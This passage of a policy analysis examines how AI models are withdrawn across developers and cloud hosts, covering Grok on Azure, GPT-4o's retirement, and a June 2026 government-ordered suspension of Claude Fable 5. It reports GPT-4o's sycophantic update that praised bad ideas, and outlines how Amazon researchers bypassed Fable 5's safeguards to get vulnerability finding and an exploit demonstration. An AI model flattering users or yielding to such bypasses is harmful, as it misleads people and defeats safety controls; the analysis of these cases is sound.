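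How far that answer would protect Microsoft depends on how it sells the model. In Copilot Studio, xAI ran Grok on computers outside Microsoft's control, and customers used it under xAI's terms. If something went wrong, Microsoft could say xAI was responsible. In Word and Excel, xAI is a subprocessor, a supplier that helps Microsoft deliver its own service, and Grok works under Microsoft's instructions and safeguards, so a customer with a complaint would naturally go to Microsoft.

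Legal action has so far targeted the developer. International Business Times' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes* (2026) describes the first lawsuits by American states over Grok's images. The two states sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November, alleging that it failed to provide adequate safeguards. One company made the model and ran the service, so the states had an obvious defendant. A similar case about Grok on Azure would involve three parties: xAI, which developed the model; Microsoft, which judged it less safe and sold it anyway; and a customer who had agreed to use a filter that Microsoft did not expect to catch everything.

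## Withdrawing a model that several companies offer

Microsoft could keep Grok 4 off Azure for twelve weeks fairly easily because none of its Azure customers relied on the model yet. Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder, especially when several companies sell it and each runs its own service. OpenAI's GPT-4o went through two ordinary withdrawals, one hurried and one slow, and both times the timetable on Azure differed from the one in ChatGPT.

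### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Over the weekend, users posted conversations in which the chatbot praised plainly bad ideas and encouraged people's anger or doubts. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the measurements and small user trials looked good.

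OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. Altman told users on X, and the company published an explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

Microsoft had nothing to reverse on Azure, where customers chose GPT-4o by dated version (May, August or November 2024). The April update changed ChatGPT and never became one of those versions. OpenAI had the right to decide, ran the only service with the fault, and acted within three days without Microsoft's involvement.

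Dated versions therefore protect a host's customers from a bad update, but they can also keep a faulty model in use. If the flattery had been in the November version, OpenAI could have repaired ChatGPT in a day while businesses on Azure kept using the flattering model until Microsoft replaced it.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. At the end of January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, noting that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but did not change its API that day.

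GPT-4o also stayed available on Azure. Microsoft sets a retirement date for each dated version it hosts and announces it to its customers. Its dates for GPT-4o were all later than ChatGPT's. For a while, people could no longer talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT but could still reach it through a business that used Azure.

Google handles other companies' models in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), on 8 July 2026 it gave customers six weeks' notice that it would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1, told them which error message they would then get and suggested newer models. Two weeks later it gave three months' notice for a group of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Because that model's weights are public, OpenAI could not have stopped Google from serving it, and anyone else can keep running it after Google stops.

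Letting each company set its own date for withdrawing a model does little harm in a routine retirement, but it is a much bigger problem when someone wants the model withdrawn the same day.

### June 2026: three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, mostly to find and repair weaknesses in software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's partners had used an earlier Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in a month (InfoQ, 2026).

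Fable 5 reached the large cloud platforms on the day of its release. Amazon offered it through Bedrock, which runs inside Amazon's infrastructure, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for (AWS, 2026). Google added it to its model catalogue. Microsoft offered it in Foundry, and its subsidiary GitHub offered it in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

According to InfoQ, Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the Copilot menu its employees use because the 30-day storage of the model's traffic conflicted with a company rule, but it kept selling the model to customers. Nobody was accusing the model of being unsafe at that point.

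Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. By wording their requests in a certain way, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the model to senior officials. Worries about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also contributed to the withdrawal.

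Amazon was a host, a large investor and a competitor of Anthropic, and its own test findings set off the withdrawal. Rivalry is an unlikely motive, since Amazon, as an investor, stood to lose from Anthropic's troubles. Amazon also apparently left Fable 5 on sale, which is odder, because as host it could have taken the model off Bedrock without anybody's permission. Its executives may have reasoned that this would achieve little while Anthropic, Google and Microsoft still offered it, and that only the government could deal with all of them at once.

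#### The letter

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the sender. The department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

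IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a claim from a source close to Anthropic, who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. Dario Amodei had argued in several calls with officials that Amazon's method was a narrow bypass that did not defeat the safeguards as a whole.

The government's order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut off their access too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Anthropic therefore decided to cut off everyone, though it had little choice if it did have only 90 minutes to comply.

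### Who switched off what

The withdrawal spread outwards from Anthropic. Some of the steps have a public record and some do not.

| Service | Reason given for the withdrawal | What customers learned | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own app and API | The government's order | Anthropic's statement of 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's request | Status notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June | 1 July |
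| GitHub Copilot | Anthropic's announcement | Note dated 12 June on the launch post | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | None in its release notes | No entry in its release notes | Soon after Anthropic's own services |
| Microsoft Foundry | None in its launch post | No correction to its launch post | Soon after Anthropic's own services |

Amazon's notice is the most informative. Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, so that Anthropic could comply with the order, and that every other model was unaffected. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), on a site that copies cloud companies' status pages, preserves the wording. Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same message.

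The notice appeared four hours and five minutes after the letter reached Anthropic. If the 90 minutes ran from the letter's arrival, the deadline had passed more than two and a half hours earlier. Amazon may have switched the models off before writing to customers, so the delay doesn't prove that the models were still running on Bedrock at nine o'clock. It does show that a host's customers can wait hours for an explanation, even when the host, the developer and the government all want the same thing.

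GitHub (2026) added an editor's note to its launch post announcing the suspension of Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot "following Anthropic's announcement". GitHub apologised, listed the Claude models that still worked and referred readers to Anthropic's statement. It did not mention any instruction from Anthropic or the government.

Google's part is the hardest to reconstruct. Its release notes record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June and of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, but not the withdrawal or return of Fable 5. The best evidence that Google took part is indirect. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which implies that all three had lost it. Google may have written privately to the customers concerned, but a business that relied on the release notes would not have learned that Fable 5 had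 been withdrawn or restored. Google had used the same page to give users of Grok 4.1 six weeks' notice and clear instructions.

#### Further down the chain

Withdrawing a model can also disrupt products whose makers had no part in the decision. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers and is unrelated to GitHub, offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant. According to GitLab's public record of the incident, *Duo* (2026), the assistant's menu still listed the model on 13 June, but everyone who picked it got an error. Users could choose another model, but the errors stopped only after GitLab's engineers removed Fable 5 from the product.

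This failure was untidy but harmless, at least for safety, because the model stopped running before the menu changed. The opposite happened at the pharmacy in the invented case of Alder and Brook, where the chat window disappeared but the model kept running. Withdrawing a model at its source affects every product built on it, even if the owners do nothing, and will break some of those products.

### Could a partner have kept a copy running?

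Amazon could have kept both models running on Bedrock, which hosted them in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. Anthropic therefore had to ask Amazon to withdraw them, and the wording of Amazon's notice is consistent with this. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic could stop the model itself. An AWS customer therefore depended on Amazon's engineers if it used Bedrock and on Anthropic's if it used Claude Platform on AWS.

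Google was in much the same position as Amazon, as it too runs its own copy of Claude.

Microsoft was less able to act alone. Foundry at first resold a service that Anthropic ran. By the end of June, Virtualization Review (2026) reports, Microsoft was advertising that Claude on Foundry ran in Azure, with Anthropic as the data processor and guarantor of the service. Under either arrangement, Anthropic operated the model and could presumably turn it off. Microsoft's engineers might have been able to restart it if the weights were on Microsoft's machines, but that would have meant taking over another company's service, a much more drastic step than leaving its own running.

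Whether Amazon or Google had the right to continue is less clear. The letter was to Anthropic, and the contracts that would show whether Anthropic can recall its models are private. The government's power came from export law, and lawyers disagreed with how it used that law, or at least found the use novel. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers how an order like this could fit the rules. One difficulty is that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the bureau that runs export controls has taken the view that potential access to something is not a release of it. The Commerce Department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would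 have covered weights came from a rule that the same administration cancelled in May 2025.

If Amazon had found these objections convincing and left Fable 5 running for its American customers, it would have faced the same problem of checking nationality that made Anthropic shut everybody out. Many employees of the companies that use Bedrock are foreign nationals. And if the offence lies in delivering the model's answers to foreigners, Amazon looks like a more obvious offender than Anthropic, because it delivers them from its own machines. Amazon would have taken a serious legal risk by continuing to sell a model that its chief executive had reportedly warned about.

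So nobody tested the limits of Anthropic's control over its partners. Every company had its own reason to comply, and Anthropic's request had the government behind it. A harder case would be if Anthropic found a fault by itself and asked for the model back, but Amazon or Google thought the fault too small to justify angering thousands of customers. The events of June are some evidence that the channel for such a request works within hours, but they don't show what a host would do if it disagreed.

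### The way back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. The government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations. This makes sense given how the withdrawal came about, because Anthropic had a short list of Mythos users and could identify them, whereas anyone with a credit card could use Fable.

Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised it on the partners' clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a developer trying the model on Bedrock that day. GitHub also announced the model's return to Copilot that day, in a post that the site traeai copied.

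The redeployed model had a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic maintains that the original finding was minor. When it repeated the researchers' work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, those models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one demonstration of an attack.

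This is the company's account of its own product, but it is specific enough that a rival could refute it, and the model's quick return suggests that officials were not greatly alarmed by what they found. They were not necessarily foolish to act, because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and on the evening of 12 June officials knew that somebody had bypassed one of them. A stronger objection is that they had no agreed way to judge how much that mattered.

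Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a system for scoring jailbreaks. Its proposal uses four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on the third, because the method was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which takes little skill. The overall rating would depend largely on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic has not yet proposed a formula. Anthropic has promised to start work on countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. The proposal does not cover who would order a withdrawal or how quickly a host would have to comply.

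### A government with a say

On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that allowed developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. The arrangement was supposed to be voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that it now works like a licence. Commerce had shown in Anthropic's case what it could do to a model already on sale, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only.

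Neither author had an official text to examine, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner lists what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and who is allowed to see it. The secrecy affects hosts as well as developers, because a host such as Amazon plans its services around models that it may have to switch off at short notice, under criteria it may not have read.

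"Licensing" may be a slightly strong word for a system in which nobody has to apply, but the answers to who may decide, who can act and who acted changed after June. Anthropic has offered the government early access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. None of its cloud partners is known to have secured the same access. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, and it complained that this process met neither condition.

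### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room as a way to stop AI workloads, the jobs that models are running. It works only on systems that somebody has connected to it. OpenAI can connect its own systems, but the copies of its models on Azure and Bedrock have run separately from them. If they still do, Control Room cannot stop those copies, and OpenAI would have to ask the cloud companies, as Anthropic did in June. Because OpenAI has moved to other clouds, it would now have more companies to ask.

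Microsoft or Amazon could agree to a connection that lets a developer withdraw its model directly. Withdrawal would then take minutes instead of hours, and the developer would not have to find the right engineer at the weekend. But the cloud company would be giving a supplier, often one that is also a competitor, the power to break its customers' software without warning. It would surely want to limit that power to safety emergencies and have some say in what counts as one.
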